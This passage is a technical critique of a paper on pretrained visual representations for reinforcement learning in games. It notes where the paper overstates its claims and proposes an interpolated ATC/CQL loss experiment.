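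But varied pretraining data alone has not guaranteed robustness. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that performed well under visual changes in both groups of tasks. In games, a fair test would include some changes the agent should ignore, such as a new background, and some it should notice, such as a new colour for dangerous objects.

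The claim about task-agnostic features has some support beyond a single ranking. After cloning, video encoders still had the highest average no matter which far game was left out. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work on why learning how an environment changes over time should produce good features.

Even so, the introduction to their paper overstates the result. It says that task-specific objectives "hinder generalization under distribution shifts", but every encoder pretrained with actions or rewards beat the random encoder on both near and far games. The paper's list of takeaways is more careful and says that these objectives lose effectiveness as the shift grows.

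The categories are also too coarse to show that task-agnostic features are the cause. ATC and conservative Q-learning differ in much more than whether they use rewards. Researchers could instead train one network on a weighted mix of the two losses, after scaling them to a similar size:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATC}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CQL}}$$

If the claim is right, raising λ from 0 to 1 should improve scores on familiar games and lower them on far games. If a mixture does best on both, there may be no need to choose between the two kinds of feature.
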